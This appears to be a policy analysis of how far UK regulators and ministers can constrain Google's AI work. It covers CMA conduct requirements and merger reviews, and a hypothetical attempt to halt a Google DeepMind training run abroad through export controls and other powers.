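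The requirement also covers content that Google collects for search and then uses in Gemini or in Vertex AI, its service for businesses. So the CMA has limited how Google trains Gemini models, even though the Gemini assistant is outside the designation.

The limit is fairly narrow. It applies only to AI output shown to people in the UK, so Google could use a model in other countries or internally even if it was trained on withheld pages. Google also doesn't have to remove content it added to a model before the publisher opted out, and it can still use withheld articles that appear in open-source datasets. The CMA justifies this last exception by saying that anyone can use those datasets, but the exception leaves publishers with less control than the rule seems to give them.

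### Google's objections

The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) sets out Google's arguments and explains why the regulator accepted or rejected them.

| Google's objection | The CMA's response |
|---|---|
| Page-level controls would require constant re-crawling of websites, which would be costly | It saw no evidence of this and kept the controls, but gave Google three extra months |
| Letting publishers opt out of fine-tuning could harm search rankings and innovation | It kept the opt-out and expected only modest costs |
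| Google would face heavier restrictions than its AI rivals | It said the rule dealt with Google's power in search and was separate from copyright policy |
| Google might have to reveal how its AI works | It let Google leave out commercial information if disclosure might significantly harm its legitimate interests |
| Google might have to credit dozens of irrelevant sources | It dropped a test based on each source's "significant contribution", but kept the duty to credit sources |
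| Regular reports and an outside audit would be excessive | It did not require an initial audit, and will accept yearly reports after the first year if generally satisfied |

Google's objection about fine-tuning became much weaker when the company later told the CMA that it did not expect to have to build an additional control.

Many publishers wanted the CMA to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could block the AI one. The CMA thought this would work about as well as the new controls but cost much more. Some publishers also doubted that opting out was realistic, because AI Overviews are so prominent. The CMA acknowledged this concern and said it might bring forward work on ensuring a "fair exchange of value" between Google and publishers.

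The rule may affect people outside Britain too. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google will introduce the controls worldwide. Google announced in March that it was developing an opt-out, after the CMA's proposal but before the final decision. British pressure probably helped, although the European Commission was also investigating Google's use of online content for AI. An opt-out is also fairly cheap for Google to provide, so its decision is weak evidence of how it would respond to a British order to stop a training run.

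The publisher rule took effect nearly 23 months after the investigation began. At that pace, the CMA could not use a new designation to deal with a model already in training.

### The other search requirements

The other three proposals concerned search rankings, users' data and the choice of search engine, according to Kennedys' *The UK digital markets regime in action*.

The CMA imposed two of them later in June 2026. Google must rank unpaid search results objectively (Saran, 2026, *CMA puts in place fair ranking measures on Google Search*). It must also let people transfer their search data to authorised companies, such as rewards platforms (Telecompaper, *CMA imposes new fair ranking, data portability requirements on Google Search*). If an AI company became authorised, users could give its assistant their Google search history, which might help the assistant compete with Gemini.

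The choice screen could matter more to AI labs. Under the September proposal, people using Google's Chrome browser on computers and iPhones would see a screen with 12 options, including AI assistants, and could not skip it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* that they could try their choice for at least a week. The CMA published responses to the proposal on 26 October (*Google's general search services*, 2026), but no final decision had appeared by early December.

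### Reviews of AI partnerships

The CMA can also block or attach conditions to a merger that could substantially reduce competition in Britain. Between 2023 and 2025 it looked at several partnerships between large technology companies and AI labs.

| Partnership | Date of decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | The CMA treated the hiring and licensing deal as a merger, but cleared it because it did not threaten competition enough |
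| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | The CMA could not investigate further, because Anthropic's British turnover and the companies' combined market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | The CMA could not investigate further, because the partnership had not given Google material influence over Anthropic |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | The CMA could not investigate further, because Microsoft already had material influence from 2019 and had not since gained control |

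The Inflection decision set the most useful precedent, because it means a company can't avoid merger control just by hiring a lab's staff instead of buying the lab. The OpenAI decision came about 15 months after the CMA first asked for comments, and it addressed only whether the CMA had the power to investigate.

Changes in the law have since made Google's deals easier to review. A lab's low British turnover is less of an obstacle to review if the other company in the deal is very large and has at least a third of some British market, as Google does in search.

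Google must also now report some deals to the CMA in advance because of its SMS designations. It must report a deal that brings its shares or votes in a company to 15%, or above 25% or 50%, if it has paid at least £25 million in total and the company has activities or customers in Britain. It must then wait five working days after the CMA accepts its report before completing the deal, unless the CMA agrees to a shorter wait. American court filings put Google's stake in Anthropic at 14% in early 2025, so Google would have to report an increase of about one percentage point.

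But the duty covers only shares, votes and joint ventures. Google would not have to report a deal like its 2024 deal with Character.AI, in which it hired the founders and licensed the technology.

In any of these reviews, the CMA would consider competition, not whether the resulting model might be dangerous. Ministers handle national security concerns about a deal under the NSI Act.

### Could the CMA require safety testing?

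If the CMA wanted Google to test whether the model behind AI Mode could help someone make a biological weapon, and to publish the results, the requirement would have to fall within one of the three objectives. Fair dealing and open choices concern how Google treats its users and whether they can switch to other services, not protecting the public from what a user might do with the model.

The trust and transparency objective is more promising, because the CMA can require information that helps people decide how to use a service. It could probably justify asking how often AI Mode gives dangerous medical advice, but not how it performed on a weapons test, which someone choosing a search engine does not need to know.

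The publisher requirement also suggests that the CMA would be cautious. It considered asking Google for measurements of how factual its AI answers were, but dropped the idea, partly because Google's rivals would not have to publish theirs. Google now has to explain only how it measures factuality.

Section 69 gives the CMA an unusual power, for its own investigations, to make a company "perform a specified demonstration or test" and hand over the results, even if they are stored abroad. If Google ignored the demand, CMA staff could insist on watching the test, though they could not use this power to enter premises outside the UK. The maximum fixed fine for ignoring the demand is 1% of the group's worldwide turnover.

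AISI would probably like that power, but the CMA can use it only for its work on digital markets, such as checking whether AI Overviews favour Google's own products. If a test happened to reveal a danger, the CMA might not be allowed to give AISI the results. The law restricts sharing such information, and one of the main exceptions is for bodies with certain statutory functions, which AISI lacks.

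### Access to models and slower development

The CMA could more easily require Google to give access to a model to competitors than to safety testers. If it added Gemini to the search designation, it might require Google to let other businesses use the model on fair terms. This could help competition, but it would spread a powerful model more widely, whereas a minister worried about the model's abilities would want to limit access to it.

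Google might cite safety in its defence. The CMA must close an investigation into a breach if the conduct benefits users enough to outweigh the harm to competition and meets other conditions. Google could argue, for instance, that it had kept a rival's AI agent off Android phones to protect people from hacking.

A rule to slow down AI development would be harder to justify. The closest type of rule the CMA can impose stops a company from using its other activities to strengthen its power in the designated activity. If training Gemini on people's search histories made Google's search business even harder to compete with, the CMA might be able to forbid that training. Google would lose some useful data but could continue training on everything else.

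The CMA could also act if Google trained a model on pages that publishers had withheld and used that model to answer people in Britain. An interim order might then require Google to stop using the model in Britain within days. Google could remove the pages and retrain the model, or keep using the original in other countries.

The CMA would struggle to justify a general limit on training, because it must consider the benefits to consumers and usually expects them to gain from better products and more competition. Under the *Padfield* principle, it could not invent a competition problem because it was worried about safety.

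Ministers can change the list of permitted types of conduct requirement by regulation if both Houses of Parliament agree. They could add safety testing of AI products, but the power does not let them add a fourth objective, so the CMA would still have to link each test to fair dealing, open choices or trust and transparency. The CMA could impose a test only on a designated company's conduct in its designated activity, so it could not require one for an unreleased model that Google did not use in search or on phones.

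### The government's growth steer

Ministers have been pushing the CMA to intervene less. In January 2025 they replaced its chair with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, initially on an interim basis. That May they issued a strategic steer, in which they asked the CMA to prioritise economic growth and investment. The CMA is independent and does not have to follow the steer, but takes it into account.

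A month after the steer, the CMA (2025) put off deciding on some possible measures against Google that were also at issue in an American court case. It cited the steer, which had encouraged it to consider where it was best placed to act. Macfarlanes' *The CMA's SMS investigations into Apple and Google* argues that the CMA's January 2026 proposals may show reduced ambition, because they left specialised search services, such as flight comparison, out of the fair ranking rule.

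The publisher requirement is evidence against that view. The CMA strengthened it after consultation by adding the opt-out from fine-tuning that Google had opposed. It also told Google that it was watching the growing use of AI agents in search and might take further action. But that dispute was about publishers' bargaining power, and the CMA could argue that intervening would help British businesses. A rule that delayed a new AI model would be much harder to reconcile with the government's emphasis on growth and with American objections to British rules for technology companies.

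## Could Britain stop a Google DeepMind training run abroad?

Ministers almost certainly could not stop a Google DeepMind training run in America within a week unless Google or the American government agreed. An invented case shows why.

On Monday 7 December 2026, AISI warns ministers that a model in training at Google DeepMind could help people with little scientific knowledge make a biological weapon. The training run is taking place in data centres in Ohio and Nebraska and has six weeks left. Google LLC controls the chips and owns the weights, and several hundred researchers in London help with the code, data and tests. Ministers want Google to stop the run by Monday 14 December.

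AISI could give that warning only if Google had chosen to show it the unfinished model. In October, Narayan told Parliament that the government had been talking to the labs and the American government to keep AISI's pre-release access to models, and that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

| Power | Who receives the order | Does the purpose fit? | Earliest binding date | Sanction | Effect on the run |
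|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's request | Google DeepMind | Yes | Never binding | None | None unless Google agrees |
| NSI Act interim order | Google LLC or DeepMind Technologies | Only if a recent deal created the risk | 7 December, if there is such a deal | Five years in prison, or a fine of up to 5% of worldwide turnover | Possibly a pause, if Google obeys |
| Telecoms vendor direction | Phone and broadband companies | Partly | Within days | 10% of relevant turnover | None |
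| Section 132 suspension | Operators of networks in Britain | Arguable | 8 December | Unlimited fine | London loses some data links |
| National security notice | Telecommunications operators in the UK | Doubtful | Within days, if a judicial commissioner approves | Court injunction | Probably none |
| Electricity directions | British electricity companies | No | 7 December | Falls on the electricity company | None |
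| Cyber Bill direction | Data centres and other regulated organisations | No, because no system is compromised | Not yet law | £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover | None |
| Data protection notice | Google LLC or DeepMind Technologies | Only for a privacy breach | 8 December | £17.5 million or 4% of group turnover | Google might have to rebuild its dataset, if it obeys |
| Online Safety Act order | Internet providers, app stores and payment firms | No | Months away | Contempt of court | None |
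| Competition order | Google | No | None without a suspected breach | 5% of daily turnover for each day | None |
| New export control order | People and companies in Britain, and British ones abroad | Yes, on one reading | Around 10 December | Ten years in prison | London has to stop helping |
| Exclusion from public contracts | Google companies that sell to the government | Arguable | After 14 December | Lost contracts | None |

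### What ministers could try in the week

The data protection notice is one of the few orders in the table that could require Google LLC itself to change how it trains a model. If the ICO already had evidence of a serious breach, it could give Google an urgent notice on Monday that took effect on Tuesday. But the notice would have to deal with privacy, and AISI's complaint is about weapons. Google would ask a court to remove the notice's urgent status, and with six weeks of the run left, it might already have trained on most of its web text. British officials also couldn't check what the chips in Ohio were doing.

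Ministers could also demand Google's research contracts on Monday and look for a recent deal to call in. If they found new terms that had recently given Google LLC wider rights over code written in London, they could call in that change and make an interim order the same day, forbidding Google to use the code until the assessment ended. Google would answer, probably correctly, that the model was just as dangerous under the old contracts.

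Britain probably could not stop a training run abroad by cutting London's data links or banning London staff from working on it. Large training runs are mostly automatic once they start. Meta reported that the run for its largest Llama 3.1 model was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days but needed significant intervention from engineers only three times.

Parliament could pass a new law in time. On Saturday 12 April 2025 it passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in a single day, so that ministers could keep the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe running against the wishes of their Chinese owner. A similar Act could name Google's training run and ban any British person or company from helping with it. The courts could then no longer object that ministers were misusing a power meant for something else. But British officials could not go to Ohio and take charge of the training run,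 as they could with the steelworks at Scunthorpe.

### Export controls on London's know-how

Export controls come closest to letting ministers stop a training run abroad. Section 2 of the Export Control Act 2002 lets them prohibit or regulate the transfer of "technology of any description" from Britain to another country. They can do the same for transfers between two foreign places if a British person or company makes or controls them.

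A transfer can happen by any means, including a conversation. If an order covered the technology involved, a researcher in London who told a colleague in California how to fix an unstable training run would need a licence. Ministers can also control technical assistance, but only alongside a related control on exports or transfers. The Export Control Act 2002 defines technical assistance as services that help, or could help, people develop, produce or use goods or technology.

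Ministers would probably need a new order, because the existing export control lists were not written with general-purpose AI in mind. They cover items that meet specific technical specifications, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute. The Export Control Order 2008 defines technology as "specific information" needed to develop, produce or use goods or software. 3PB, a barristers' chambers, says a model falls within that definition only if it contains or conveys technical information required for a controlled item. It is unclear whether model weights contain or convey such information.

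Ministers can also require a licence for something not on the lists by writing to the exporter, but only on narrow grounds. One is a link to a programme to make weapons of mass destruction. Since 13 May 2026, another is a risk that the technology will end up in a sanctioned country, according to Akin Gump's *UK Introduces Sanctions End‑Use Controls* (2026). Neither ground fits Google's data centres in Ohio and Nebraska. Even if a model could help a terrorist make a weapon, Google does not intend it for a weapons programme.

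A new order could avoid these limits. The Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers describe technology by its possible uses, so an order could cover "technology for training AI models" above a certain size. The American government wrote a rule of this kind in January 2025. It would have controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the next administration withdrew it before companies had to comply.

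The Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers impose controls only for certain purposes, including protecting Britain's security. Ministers could argue that know-how from London was helping to build a model that someone might use against Britain. Using export controls for this reason would fit the Act's purpose much better than using a privacy notice or a power cut would fit the purposes of the laws behind them. Google could reply that the technology was going to an ally, and that ministers really wanted to control what an American company did in America.

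The Act also bars ministers from restricting ordinary scientific communication, or stopping people from publishing information, unless this is necessary. An order would therefore have to distinguish between helping with a particular run and discussing machine learning at a conference.

Ministers would also have to check existing export licences. Britain issues open general licences, which let many exporters send listed items to approved destinations without applying each time. In 2026 it introduced a consolidated one for dual-use items (those with both civil and military uses), though Squire Patton Boggs notes that the underlying legislation did not change. If such a licence covered exports of the new technology to the United States, the order would not stop them.

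With all of this in place, ministers could make it a crime for London staff to help with the run, but they could not recover the code, data and advice that Google already had in America. Google LLC is not a British company, so it could generally copy the weights from Ohio to Nebraska without British permission.

The order might make the model more dangerous. Some of DeepMind's safety researchers work in London, and a ban on helping with the run would stop them from testing the model or training it to refuse dangerous requests. Ministers could license safety work while banning the rest, but the two overlap. For example, making a model follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and its usefulness.

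### The American order of June 2026

The American government has already used export controls to cut off access to frontier models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The company could not reliably tell which users were American, so it switched off both models worldwide.

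The official reason was cyber security, after reports claimed that users could get round Fable 5's safeguards and use it to attack computer systems. Anthropic had shown the model to the government before release, but this cooperation did not protect it from the order. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. On 26 June the government let a limited group of vetted users access Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a system for checking users' nationality, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organisations, according to SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*.

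The order applied to foreign nationals, even those in the United States. That caused trouble for companies with international teams. Legion, a legal technology company, sued the American government because its developers in Canada had lost access. The government lifted the order before any court had ruled on it.

Britain could not do the same to Google. The Commerce Department can send a single company an "is informed" letter that adds a licence requirement for a particular product, and has used these letters to restrict Nvidia's sales to China. British ministers can write to an exporter too, but only on the narrower grounds above. Refusing would also have been very risky for Anthropic because its leaders, staff and most of its servers were in the United States, whereas Google has only some of its DeepMind staff in Britain.

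The American order was also easier to obey than a British order to stop training would be, because it concerned access to two finished models and Anthropic could keep training others. Even the US government, which has the most power over frontier labs, has not publicly used export controls to stop a training run.

An American order like this could also cut off DeepMind's London staff from Gemini, the model they were helping to train, since most of them are presumably not American. The US government could therefore separate the London office from the run more easily than British ministers could.

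### If the facts were different

If Google were training the model in a British data centre, the building would be within British jurisdiction, but ministers would still have no power that clearly let them stop the run. Their best chance would be to call in a recent lease or purchase of chips and order a pause the same day.

A run on a public supercomputer would be easier to stop. The government funds Isambard-AI in Bristol, and a lab would use it on terms that the university and the government had set. They could perhaps end the lab's access under those terms without any statutory power. But a lab that needed frontier levels of compute would not use Isambard-AI.

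If the only copy of the weights was in Britain, an export control order could do much more, because it would apply before anything left the country. Google could still use the model in London, but could not lawfully send it to America for further training or sale. The order would need to be secret until it took effect, since Google could copy the weights abroad within hours of hearing about it. Ministers would also need to know that there was no other copy, and they could rarely be sure of that because Google routinely stores data in many places.

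Ministers would have the most power over a British-owned lab. Suppose its founders and researchers live in London and it is training a model on rented chips in Ohio. An export control order could ban the lab from sending code and instructions to Ohio and from moving the weights between foreign data centres. The lab has no American parent to continue the run without it. Its directors would risk prison if they told staff to ignore the order. Ministers could also call in any recent investment that had paid for the chips. They might well stop the run within a week, though the chips could keep running until somebody in London logged in and stopped them.

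The same order would stop a British start-up but barely delay Google, so a founder who expected ministers to use their powers often would have good reason to sell the company to an American buyer or register it in Delaware from the start.

Now suppose Google has finished the model and wants to release it to British users. Constantin reports that Byrne, the chair of the business committee, believes Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain even if it can't control what happens elsewhere. He is right, but ministers would still have too few powers at the time of release, since neither Ofcom nor the CMA could act on AISI's warning alone. An urgent data protection notice would work better than it would against the training run, because it would concern British users' data and Google could comply by closing the service in Britain. Google might also agree to delay the British launch if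 ministers asked, since it would keep the model and lose only a small part of its market for a few weeks.

### What could Britain threaten?

Google's London researchers matter more to it than anything else it has in Britain. Some of them would be hard to replace, but Google benefits from their work over years. During any one week of a run already under way, it could hand their tasks to people in California.

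DeepMind's researchers have more influence than ministers do. In April 2025, about 300 of its London staff were reportedly trying to join a union, partly because they objected to military contracts. If senior researchers thought a model was too dangerous to finish, they could refuse to work on it, resign or warn the public. Ministers can't order them to do this, but better legal protection for whistleblowers would make it easier.

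Ministers could also put pressure on DeepMind Technologies by giving it a valid order, because its directors could face personal penalties if it disobeyed. But the company could obey by stopping its own work. Its directors have no authority over Google LLC's data centres, so a court can't punish them for failing to stop a training run there.

Google's British revenue is a much bigger target. Alphabet no longer publishes a separate figure for Britain. In January 2025 the CMA said that search advertising cost nearly £500 per British household a year, which comes to about £14 billion, and most of that goes to Google. But no existing law lets ministers cut off that income on the grounds that Google is training a dangerous model. Parliament would have to pass one and decide whether to block the country's main search engine. Thousands of small businesses rely on Google for customers, so ministers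 would face pressure to give in before Google did.

Public contracts are easier to withdraw but worth less. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence gave Google Cloud a £400 million contract, equal to a little over half a day of Alphabet's 2024 revenue. Under the Procurement Act 2023 ministers can bar a supplier from public contracts if they decide it threatens national security, but they have to investigate first, and the supplier then has eight working days to challenge the decision in court. Ministers would miss the deadline for stopping the training run, and the ministry would need to find another cloud provider.

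### The costs of trying

If ministers banned London staff from helping with American training runs, Google could keep the office open but move the most sensitive work to California the next day and hire its next few hundred researchers in other countries. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both just taken much larger London offices, would probably reconsider how many researchers to put in them. Britain would then have even less influence over the next run.

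AISI might also lose access to unreleased models. According to Constantin, officials fear that AISI could lose early access to American AI tools even if Britain only created a new regulator. The loss would matter because AISI recently found that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours. In the invented case, ministers know about the danger only because Google let AISI see the model. If they respond with an order, labs may show AISI less next time, which is a good reason not to use a weak power just to appear to act.

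The American government could retaliate. In August 2025 President Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that regulated or taxed American technology companies. That December, the United States barred five Europeans, including two Britons, from entering the country over their work on online regulation and disinformation.

Trump's administration has also used the Tech Prosperity Deal as leverage. Britain and the United States signed this non-binding agreement on AI, quantum computing and nuclear power in September 2025, and American companies announced about £31 billion of British investment alongside it. Three months later the United States suspended work on it over trade disputes, including disputes about Britain's digital services tax and food standards. None of these disputes concerned AI safety, but the suspension shows how easily Washington can link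 separate issues. An order against a large American company's most valuable project would provoke Washington far more than British food standards do.

Some retaliation would hurt America too. In a press release on the paper *Sovereign by necessity?*, the University of Surrey compares access to frontier models with satellite navigation. Europe built Galileo, Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou partly because America might deny them its GPS signal. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that unexplained restrictions on AI could similarly make America's allies duplicate its models. Britain has strong research but little frontier development of its own, so it would find duplicating Gemini much harder than Google would find duplicating its London team.

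### Would Britain lose access to new models?

Reynolds, the business secretary, has made this risk central to the argument against an AI law. Reynolds said that passing one would not make the dangers disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). A delay could do real harm. Smith gives the example of a serious flaw in the programming language PHP that researchers found using OpenAI's tools in October 2026.

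The best evidence on delays comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The paper covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and uses public sources to judge why some reached Europe later than the United States or not at all. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases, about 15% in the UK and 26% in the EU, compared with 7% and 11% for the four companies together.

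Regulation appeared to be the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. Data protection was the biggest obstacle, especially for models that handled images, sound or live video. The researchers thought the EU fared worse than Britain, despite similar privacy laws, because its regulators enforced them more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to AI.

So Reynolds is right that rules can delay models, but the study suggests that the effect on Britain has been small. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index at the time. Delays also became less common, and the researchers found none among models publicly released in the first five months of 2026. They found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, though regulators could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. GovAI suggests that American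 national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

We can't infer from the study how Google would react to an order to stop a training run, because the companies in it were deciding whether to change a product or wait for legal advice. An order to abandon a frontier model would threaten the whole business, and Google might pull its newest models out of Britain to discourage other countries from issuing similar orders.

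### The case for British bargaining power

Some people think ministers have more influence over AI labs than they realise. Labs want British customers and researchers, and have expanded in London even as MPs called for stricter laws. Google has also changed products under British pressure, most recently by giving publishers more control over its AI answers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes Britain as a global leader in coordinating AI safety efforts and recommends a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks Britain could also gain influence by exporting its expertise in testing AI.

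In evidence published by UK Parliament, a government witness made a version of this argument and described building a "ladder of strategic leverage", starting with securing enough of the things Britain can't make for itself. The witness had negotiated for 100,000 AI chips to come to the UK. More British compute would give labs more to lose here, although chips from an American company would also give the US government something else to withhold.

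How far this bargaining power goes depends on what ministers ask for. Suppose they asked Google for a two-week pause so that AISI could finish its tests. Google could save a checkpoint and resume later. If the run used 100,000 H100 chips that rent for about $2 an hour each, idling them would cost about $67 million, which Google probably earns from British search advertising in about two days. The full cost would be higher, because a competitor might release a better model in the meantime, but it would still be small compared with the cost of a long dispute in a market worth billions of pounds a year. Google might well agree, particularly if AISI had shown it convincing evidence and ministers were asking its competitors to pause too.

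Asking Google to abandon the model would be very different, because Google might have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the run and built its plans for the next year around the result. Ministers would have to threaten a loss on a similar scale, such as blocking Google's British services, and Google would doubt that they meant it.

Bargaining power also takes time to use. The CMA took almost two years to bring its publisher rule into force. To be able to secure a pause within a week, ministers would need to agree terms with Google well before any warning, including who decides that a model is dangerous and what Google gets for stopping. They would also need the American government to accept the arrangement, or at least not to tell Google to ignore it.
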